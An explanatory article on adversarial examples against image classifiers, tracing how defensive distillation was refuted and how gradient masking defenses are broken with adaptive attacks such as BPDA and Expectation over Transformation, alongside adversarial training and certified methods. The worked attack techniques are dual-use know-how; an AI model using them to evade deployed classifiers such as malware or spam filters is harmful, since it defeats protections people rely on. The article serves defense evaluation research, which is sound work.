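# Why refuted machine learning defenses persist in industry guidance and vendor practice

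## Adversarial examples and what it means to break a defense

Defensive distillation is a way of training neural networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained this way was no harder to fool than an ordinary one. In July 2026, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, still listed defensive distillation among the techniques that can make a model robust.

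Many other defenses have failed in the same way. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense soon turned out to be incorrect. These failures matter wherever someone has a reason to attempt an evasion attack, which means fooling a model that is already in use. A malware author wants a malicious file to pass as harmless, and a spammer wants the same for an email. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list known cases in which vision systems mistook stop signs for speed limit signs and altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

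### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of pixel brightness values and puts them through many layers of arithmetic. This produces a logit for each class, which is a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If there are two classes and the logit for "stop sign" is 0.9 higher than the logit for "speed limit", the probabilities are 71% and 29%. If it is 5 higher, the probability of "stop sign" is more than 99%.

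Developers train the network to minimize a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. To reduce it, they compute its gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each of the network's parameters increases. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels instead, and shifts each pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

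A made-up classifier with four pixels, *a* to *d*, shows the effect. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the lead of "stop sign" over "speed limit" is

lead = 3*a* − 2*b* + 4*c* − *d*

For an image with pixels 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the lead is 1.2 − 1.0 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the classifier gives "stop sign" with 71% probability. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. The gradient of the lead is the four weights 3, −2, 4 and −1, so the attacker darkens *a* and *c* by 0.1 and brightens *b* and *d* by 0.1. This lowers the lead by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0, to −0.1, and the classifier now gives "speed limit" with 52.5% probability. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.1, only this one flips the answer. The attacker can find it directly from the gradient, but random noise would probably miss it.

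Real images are easier to attack because the attacker can spread the change across many more pixels. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny color photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Experiments usually let the attacker change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. If each number had a weight of only 0.05, changes of that size could together move the lead by 4.8, enough to cut confidence in the right answer from 92% to 8%.

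In a real network, unlike a simple weighted sum, the gradient shifts as the image changes. Attackers therefore take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change within the limit. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses 100 steps of 2/255 by default. On an undefended network, according to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), the loss climbs quickly along the gradient and stays high, so an attack that follows the gradient is sure to succeed. On the RobustBench leaderboard, for example, an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly gets 0.0% right once an attacker may change each number by up to 8/255.

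### Threat models and adaptive attacks

That 0.0% is the network's robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a set limit. An image should count only if no permitted change causes an error. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The result is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

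The figure is also meaningless without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The 8/255 limit is part of the threat model. It suits photographs, where a small change doesn't alter the content, but it would make little sense for malware, where the attacker can rewrite the file freely as long as it still causes harm. Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

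Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows which defense is in place, even in the black-box case. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, keeping the keys secret and the algorithm public. A defense may still keep something small and replaceable secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but it should not rely on its design staying secret.

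An attacker with that knowledge can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defense that hid random parts of an image and reconstructed the picture from what was left before classifying it. An attack that accounted for the reconstruction and averaged over the randomness cut accuracy to between 13% and 15%.

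Many defense papers skipped testing against attacks adapted to the defense, or did it half-heartedly, and reported that their method stopped the attacks already in the literature. This is weak evidence because those attacks were tuned on networks without the new defense and may well fail for reasons that have little to do with safety. For instance, a defense can scramble the gradients that an attack follows without removing any adversarial examples. A designer who keeps adjusting a defense until the known attacks fail has also, in effect, fitted it to those attacks. Carlini and Wagner advise designers to find out *why* an attack fails and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt it to succeed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* offers a rougher check: a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when tested with a stronger attack.

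### Broken, weaker than claimed, or good only against attackers who do not adapt

People often call a defense "broken" when they mean one of several things, and the differences matter for anyone deciding whether to recommend it.

A defense is broken when an adaptive attack removes most of its claimed protection while staying within the threat model the defense was designed for. Carlini and colleagues apply the threat-model condition strictly. If the designers claimed robustness to changes up to a certain total size, an attack that needs larger changes, or changes measured in another way, may be useful to the field but does not break the defense.

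The bottom of the RobustBench table includes clear cases of broken defenses. ClusTR keeps 91.03% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.00% under attack. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, published at a leading conference in 2020, keep 0.26% under attack. The k-winners-take-all defense, which changes how a network's units switch on, kept 18.50% under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench runs on every entry. More attempts with two of those attacks lowered that to 7.40%, and an adaptive evaluation of a different model with the same defense reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

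Other defenses are weaker than claimed but still give real protection. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a filtering operation to networks that have already been through adversarial training (described below). Under AutoAttack, two such networks scored 75.28% and 72.08%, both improvements on the originals. Attacks that worked around the filter lowered those scores to 73.10% and 68.94%, below the 73.71% and 71.07% of the same networks without it. The models are still among the most robust available, but the filter no longer has any measured benefit, and the remaining protection comes from the adversarial training. *MeanSparse* did include an adaptive attack on a smaller network, where the improvement held up, but an adaptive test can miss weaknesses if the attack is not strong enough.

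Finally, a defense may be useful only against attackers who do not adapt. Defensive distillation cut one existing attack's success rate to 0.45%, but a modified version of the same attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. The defense is broken because it does not do what its designers claimed, though it may still be useful, depending on who is attacking. It is a mistake to read the 0.45% as support for the original claim. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying that case on its own.

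### Defenses that have held up

Adversarial training has the best record among practical methods. At each step of training, developers attack the current version of the network, then adjust its parameters so that it classifies the altered images correctly. This minimizes the worst loss that the attack can find within the limit, rather than the loss on the unaltered images, as ordinary training does. The attack has to be strong, because a network trained against a weak one-step attack can learn to distort its gradients, which makes it look robust when it isn't.

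A 2018 model that set the pattern for later work still has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 after years of attempts to improve attacks. Larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic training images have since raised the top RobustBench result to 73.71%. The best figure from 2025 or 2026 appears to be 74.97%, which Wu, Song and colleagues reported at a 2025 conference in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone, though the network is a standard one without an added component that might mislead the attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher figure, 75.28%, but this is the MeanSparse model's AutoAttack score, which stronger attacks had already reduced.

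Even the best of these models gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong, on a test with ten classes and thumbnail-sized pictures. Accuracy is lower on harder tests. With 100 classes, Wu and colleagues reached 44.07% on attacked images. On ImageNet, which has full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, Bunzel lists a top score of 62.12% with attacks held to half the usual limit. That is the highest score on the leaderboard, but higher scores have been reported elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported a score 11.4 points above the previous record, from a model trained on a far larger collection of web images.

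Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary model on the same data and found average losses of 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Much of that gap comes from comparing older network designs with newer ones. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 points. Training robust models also takes a lot of computation, since every update involves an attack. Wu and colleagues used ten attack steps per update, and their best CIFAR-10 model trained for 10,000 rounds on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The protection is also narrow. *Auto-ART* found that testing such models on several kinds of change exposed failures that the usual test had missed.

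Certified methods prove that no change below a certain size can flip the classifier's answer, instead of searching for attacks. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 10, so changing each pixel by at most ε can move the lead by at most 10ε. The lead was 0.9, so no change smaller than 0.09 per pixel can flip the answer, whatever the attack. The 10 is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes, and the guaranteed radius is the lead divided by that constant.

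Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a deep network usually gives a number so large that the guarantee is worthless. Lipschitz networks solve this by keeping every layer's constant at 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach up to networks with billions of parameters. The other leading method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. It works with almost any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and certifying one image requires running the classifier thousands of times. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks these two approaches as the current best for changes measured by total length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).

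| Defense | Test | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RobustBench) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 (RobustBench) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, leaderboard's best (RobustBench) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Adversarial training (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 95.76% | 74.97% |
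| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | total length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7%, certified |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | total length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2%, certified |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | total length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4%, certified |

The certified 81.7% covers much smaller changes than the 74.97% from adversarial training in the row above it, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with a total length of about 1.74, twelve times the 36/255 in the table. At the usual limit, certified models have had much lower accuracy. One from 2020 on RobustBench classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its measured robust accuracy is 32.64%, so the true value is known almost exactly.

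A certificate also applies only to the images for which someone has computed it. Carlini and colleagues point out that proving no small change can flip the model's answer on a set of test images proves nothing about new images.

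## Defensive distillation: the proposal and its refutation

Distillation began as a way to make neural networks smaller. A large network first learns a task, and a smaller one then learns to reproduce the large network's output probabilities instead of the plain labels. The probabilities carry more information than the labels. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the label is just "7", but the large network might give 60% to 7 and 40% to 1, and the small network can learn from both probabilities.

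Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation as a defense. They gave both networks the same size and design because they wanted the second to be harder to fool, not smaller.

### The method

The defense relies on a small change to the softmax. Before the usual calculation, the developer divides every logit *z* by a number T, called the temperature:

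probability of class *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(*zⱼ*/T) over all classes *j*)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher T shrinks the differences between logits, which makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and a logit gap of 6, the leading class has a probability of 99.75% at T = 1. At T = 100 the gap shrinks to 0.06, and the probability falls to 51.5%.

The procedure has four steps:

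1. Train a network on the ordinary labels with T set high, for example at 100.
2. Run that network on the training images at the same T and record the probabilities it gives to each class. These are the "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, using the soft labels and the same T.
4. Set T back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to help for two reasons. First, ordinary labels push a network to be fully confident even when an image is ambiguous, and they thought soft labels would keep it from overfitting the training images. Second, they derived the gradient of the softmax and found that, for given logits, a higher T makes every probability less sensitive to every pixel, which should make gradient-based attacks harder.

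The second argument has a gap, since T returns to 1 before anyone attacks the network. The paper offered the intuition that the lower sensitivity from training at a high temperature would persist in the network's weights, but acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

### The original tests

Papernot and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They attacked it with the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which some of them had helped to design. JSMA finds the pixels that would do most to produce a chosen wrong answer, changes them by a large amount, and repeats this until the network outputs that answer or the attack has changed 112 values in the image, which is 14% of the pixels in an MNIST digit.

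Papernot et al. tried to make the network assign each of the nine wrong labels to each of 100 images, for a total of 900 attempts per dataset. On MNIST, 95.89% of the attempts succeeded against an ordinary network, and 0.45%, or about four attempts, succeeded against a network distilled at temperature T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

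Defensive distillation reduced the network's gradients to almost zero on most CIFAR-10 test images. The average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" presented this as evidence that the network had become smoother, so that an attacker would have to alter an image more to change its classification.

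Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only one attack and that others might still work. They were less cautious about adaptive attacks, writing that even if an attacker knew about the defense, "it is not clear how he could exploit this". When they presented the work at a leading security conference on May 24, 2016, their closing slide listed the defense's easy implementation and low overhead. Less than two months later, Carlini and Wagner published an adaptive attack that needed only small changes to JSMA.

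### Why it seemed to work

The temperature argument assumes that the logits stay the same as T increases, but in practice training changes them. The loss keeps pushing the network toward high confidence in the right answer, and if the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can reach the same confidence by making its logits about 100 times larger. The soft labels don't prevent this, because they come from a first network whose logits have already grown in the same way.

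The table below shows this for two classes, assuming that the distilled network's logits are exactly 100 times those of an ordinary network. In this example, changing one pixel's brightness by one unit changes the ordinary network's logit gap by 10 and therefore changes the distilled network's gap by 1,000.

| | Logit gap | Gap after dividing by T | Probability of the wrong class | Gradient for the pixel |
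|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, T = 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.25% | 0.025 |
| Distilled network in training, T = 100 | 600 | 6 | 0.25% | 0.025 |
| Distilled network in use, T = 1 | 600 | 600 | about 10⁻²⁶¹, stored as 0 | 0 |

Most neural network software uses 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the wrong class's probability to zero. The gradient contains that probability as a factor, so it also becomes zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

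The distilled network is just as easy to fool. Suppose a change to the image takes the ordinary network's gap from 6 to −1. The same change takes the distilled network's gap from 600 to −100, so both networks give the wrong answer. To find that change, an attacker only has to divide the logits by 100 before the softmax, which restores the gradient in the second row.

Real networks behave much like this example. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482, or 83 times as much, for one distilled at T = 100.

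With hindsight, the original paper contained signs of the problem. Gradients of 10⁻⁴⁰ are near the limit of what 32-bit numbers can store. The confidence figures were also suspicious. Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over all CIFAR-10 test images, counting wrong answers as zero, and got 81.06% at T = 20. A network distilled at that temperature classified 81.39% of the images correctly, so its average confidence when it was right must have been more than 99%. At T = 1 that average was roughly 90%. Papernot and colleagues regarded the extra confidence as a benefit.

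### The first attack: a modified JSMA

JSMA exists in two versions. The published version measures how each pixel affects the logits, but Papernot and his co-authors told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the probabilities instead when they attacked distilled networks. Both versions fail against distillation, for different reasons. The version that uses probabilities fails because of the vanishing gradients.

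The version of the attack that uses logits gives every logit equal weight, whether or not it affects the network's answer. If a class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, but the attack treats the rise as harmful and may pass over a pixel that would have helped. This flaw does little harm on an ordinary network, but distillation magnifies it by making all the logits larger.

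Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack with two small changes. They still used the probabilities, but divided the logits by the temperature T before computing them. They also scored each pixel by subtracting its effect on other classes from its effect on the target class, instead of multiplying the two. These changes let them search single pixels instead of every pair, which made the attack 768 times more efficient.

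At T = 100, the modified attack achieved its 96.4% success rate by changing 36 pixels on average, far fewer than the 112 in the original tests. It also worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so this difference doesn't mean that distillation makes a network weaker, but it gives no sign that distillation adds protection.

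This first paper covered only MNIST and measured the size of a change only by the number of pixels altered. A defender could still have hoped that distillation worked on other data or against other kinds of change.

### The second paper: three stronger attacks

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, closed off most of that hope with attacks that don't depend on the softmax at all. Each one searches for the change that minimizes

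size of the change + *c* × *f*(changed image)

The function *f* must be zero or less exactly when the network gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and *c* sets its weight. Of the seven candidates tested for *f*, the best was the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, with negative values counted as zero. If the target class has a logit of 300 and the leading class has 900, *f* is 600 and still has a usable gradient, even though the target's probability has rounded to zero. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probabilities and which earlier work had suggested most often. The changes it found were up to three times larger.

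The three attacks differ in how they measure the size of the change to an image. The first minimizes the total length of the change. The second minimizes the number of changed pixels, by running the first attack repeatedly and each time ruling out a pixel that contributed little. The third minimizes the largest change to any single pixel, by penalizing every change above a threshold and lowering the threshold by 10% after each success. Carlini and Wagner chose these measures because researchers already used all three, and because the inventors of defensive distillation had claimed security under two of them. The attacks therefore stayed within the threat model the defense was supposed to cover.

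At T = 100, all three attacks succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The next table shows the average change needed to force a randomly chosen wrong answer, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Total length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
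| Largest change to one pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". That is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where two of the attacks needed changes about 80% larger than without distillation. But a maximum change of 0.023 to any pixel value is about 6/255, still below the usual limit of 8/255, and Carlini and Wagner judged the altered CIFAR-10 images visually indistinguishable from the originals.

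Carlini and Wagner also tested the original paper's finding that a higher temperature helps, by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate of JSMA fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and his co-authors had found. But the average change that Carlini and Wagner's own total-length attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail more often without increasing the change needed to fool the network.

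A final experiment attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and Carlini and Wagner expected this to happen more often when the first network is very confident in its wrong answer. They therefore ran the attack until the target class's logit exceeded every other by at least a chosen margin, κ. They made these adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. At κ = 40, all of them fooled it. Between two ordinary networks, κ of about 20 was enough for nearly all of them to work, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it. An attacker can use this method without seeing the distilled network's parameters.

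### How the inventors responded

On July 19, 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported a second success for the defense in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They tested it against the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in one step, following the sign of that pixel's gradient. On MNIST, with a step of 0.3, the attack fooled an ordinary network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time. They did not mention Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had come out the same month.

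Saturation explains at least part of this result. The attack uses the sign of the gradient, which gives a direction even when the gradient is tiny. When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. However, when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T for this attack too, distillation still stopped it, and they said they could not explain why.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and several co-authors showed that the distilled network was still vulnerable. Their attacker sends inputs to the defended network, records its answers, and trains a substitute network to imitate it. The substitute is not distilled, so its gradients are intact. The researchers tested the fast gradient sign method against networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100. The attack failed when they computed it directly on the distilled network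 but succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on the substitute. Attackers with less access therefore did better than attackers with full access, which should not happen if a network is robust. By November 2016, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a survey that Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote, also reported that a black-box attack could evade the defense.

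The inventors' later writing for wider audiences was accurate but often put the favorable results first. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Papernot co-wrote, named defensive distillation and adversarial training as the only two methods that had provided "a significant defense", then said that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both. This understated the problem for distillation, since the first successful attack had required less computation than the one it replaced.

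In the same month, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that distillation "accidentally" performs a kind of gradient masking, hiding useful gradients but leaving the adversarial examples in place. By July 2018, two of the method's inventors had conceded in one of computing's main general-readership magazines that both black-box attacks and computationally intensive iterative attacks could break it (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018, *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*). The same article still explained why distillation "works", so a reader who stopped a paragraph early would have thought the defense held.

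### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) made the most direct concession in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, which attempted to repair the method. They accepted that attackers could evade the original version by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended network or by using stronger optimization. They wrote that the method destroyed the gradients some attacks need instead of reducing the model's errors.

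Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the saturation. The first network trains in the usual way and then classifies each training image about 20 times, with some of its units randomly switched off each time. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is uncertain about that image. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and each training label is split between the correct class and the outlier class according to the first network's uncertainty. In their main setting, the label for the most uncertain training image is 90% outlier and 10% correct class, and the label for an image half as uncertain is 45% outlier and 55% correct class. They also added a loss term meant to help against very small changes. They hoped the second network would either classify an adversarial example correctly or flag it as an outlier.

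Papernot and McDaniel tested the new version only on MNIST and called their evaluation preliminary. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them. Three attacks that fooled an undefended network more than 90% of the time did much worse against the defended one, as long as the changes to the images were small. One of the three, an optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work, still succeeded at a range of settings. Attacks made through a substitute network did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that the new version hides its gradients less than the old one did. But the results are weak evidence of robustness, because Papernot and McDaniel did not adapt the attacks to the new design except by never choosing the outlier class as a target.

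The revision seems to have had little influence. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of it or an attack designed to break it. It is mentioned mainly in surveys. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) presents it as a fix for "numerical instabilities" and says only that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against distillation. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes both the failure and the revision, then quotes the inventors' view that the method is most appealing because defenders don't have to generate adversarial examples.

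The 2017 paper's revision drops the high temperature that defined defensive distillation, so even if the revision works, it would not justify recommending the original. Readers of such summaries could easily conclude that the paper had rescued the original method.

### Robust distillation is a different method

Researchers also use distillation to pass robustness from one network to another. This works under some conditions, and can be confused with defensive distillation because the names are similar. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) wanted small networks that could run on phones and still resist attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, they used a "teacher" network that had already been through adversarial training to train a smaller "student".

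In their experiments, distillation passed on robustness from an adversarially trained teacher but did not create any itself. They first distilled an ordinary CIFAR-10 teacher at a temperature of 30, much as in defensive distillation. A student of the same design classified 94.92% of ordinary images correctly, but both it and the teacher had a robust accuracy of 0.0% under a 20-step gradient attack. They then used an adversarially trained teacher with a robust accuracy of 44.46%. A student of the same design reached 40.13% and a smaller one reached 38.21%, although neither had seen an adversarial example during training.

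Even that transfer was unreliable. A larger teacher with a robust accuracy of 45.75% produced a student with only 5.46%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 28.36% and 1.30%. Goldblum and colleagues therefore added adversarial examples to the student's training. At each step they attacked the student, then trained it to give the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gave the original. With this method, the small student reached 50.22%, above its teacher's 44.46%. All these figures come from a single attack, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

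Researchers still study this family of methods, now often called "adversarial distillation". Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied why a more robust teacher often fails to improve its student and sometimes makes it worse. They trace the problem to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about those images, the student memorizes noise in them, and the noise eventually overwhelms what it has learned. An uncertain teacher does less harm. Soft labels matter here, as defensive distillation's inventors had hoped, but only as a supplement to adversarial training. Defensive distillation includes no adversarial training, so none of these results support it.

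## Gradient masking, input transformations and detectors

Defensive distillation is one case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples remain but the usual search can't find them. The attack then fails in experiments, just as it would against a robust model, and this has misled the designers of many other defenses.

### Three ways to mask a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three kinds of gradient masking caused by a defense's design.

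Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They occur when a defense includes a non-differentiable step, whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly, or when its arithmetic is numerically unstable, as in defensive distillation. For example, if a defense rounds every pixel to one decimal place, 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4. Such a small change to the pixel has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero.

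Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an input. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off a different random set of the network's units on every run. The gradient an attacker computes on one run may therefore be wrong for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that put an image through a long loop of computation before classifying it. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a model of natural images to rebuild each image as a more probable one. The gradient through such a loop is a product of one factor per step. After 100 steps, the product is about 10⁻³⁰ if every factor is 0.5 and about 10³⁰ if every factor is 2, and an attacker can't use a gradient that small or that large.

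Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs. The signs don't distinguish between the three kinds of masking, but each one suggests that an attack is not searching properly:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps. Extra steps should only help, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information. Thermometer encoding, which shatters gradients by turning each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, showed this sign. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples from a different network.
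- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so the success rate should be 100%. Defense-GAN, which runs a long loop before classifying, failed this check: its designers' unlimited attack fooled even the most vulnerable version only 30% of the time.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient misses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports this for a randomized classifier. Standard attacks had done little to it, but a few thousand random trials cut its accuracy on MNIST below 50%.
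- Allowing larger changes does not raise the attack's success rate.

Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not catch every case.

### Two ways around a masked gradient

Many defenses process the input first and then hand it to an ordinary classifier. If *g* is the processing step and *f* the classifier, the defended model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the chain rule gives its gradient:

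gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) = (gradient of *f* at the point *g*(*x*)) × (slope of *g* at *x*)

When *g* rounds its input, the second factor is zero and the whole gradient disappears. But a processing step has to leave the picture looking much the same, or the classifier would no longer recognize it. So *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, and the slope of a function that returns its input unchanged is 1. The attacker can therefore use

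gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ gradient of *f* at the point *g*(*x*)

Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense to get the model's output, and ignores the non-differentiable step only when computing the gradient.

Suppose the four-pixel classifier, with its lead of 3*a* − 2*b* + 4*c* − *d*, first rounds each pixel to one decimal place. Rounding doesn't change the image 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, but the true gradient is now zero for every pixel. An attacker who ignores the rounding still gets gradient values of 3, −2, 4 and −1, and shifts each pixel by 0.1 to lower the lead, reaching 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 1.0. Rounding doesn't change those values either, so the lead is −0.1 and the classifier gives the wrong answer, as it did without the defense.

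BPDA also works on steps that change the input a lot, if the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The attack usually needs more iterations because the gradients are slightly inaccurate. It became much weaker or useless when the smooth function replaced the original step in computing the model's output as well as the gradient.

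Randomized defenses call for an average. Suppose the defense applies a random transformation *t* before classifying. An attacker wants a change that works for most draws of *t*, which means raising the average loss over all of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

gradient of the average of *f*(*t*(*x*)) ≈ (1/*k*) × [gradient of *f*(*t*₁(*x*)) + … + gradient of *f*(*tₖ*(*x*))]

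where *t*₁ to *tₖ* are fresh random draws at every step of the attack. The parts of the gradient that depend on a particular draw tend to cancel out, and the parts that all draws share remain. This is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. The number of draws can be small: ten per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning. If a defense is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

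For long loops, the attacker can also search over the inputs *z* of a function *h* instead of over images. The function is chosen so that the loop doesn't change its outputs, meaning *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and the attacker can then leave the loop out of the calculation.

### The defenses accepted at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They examined all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had set. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

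| Method | Masking | Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Five input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
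| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows use different datasets and limits, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, the original claim for cascade adversarial training was only 16%.

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and sometimes changes those images enough to spoil the attack. Much of the remaining protection in Defense-GAN's 55% result therefore seems to come from flaws in the search rather than from the idea behind the defense.

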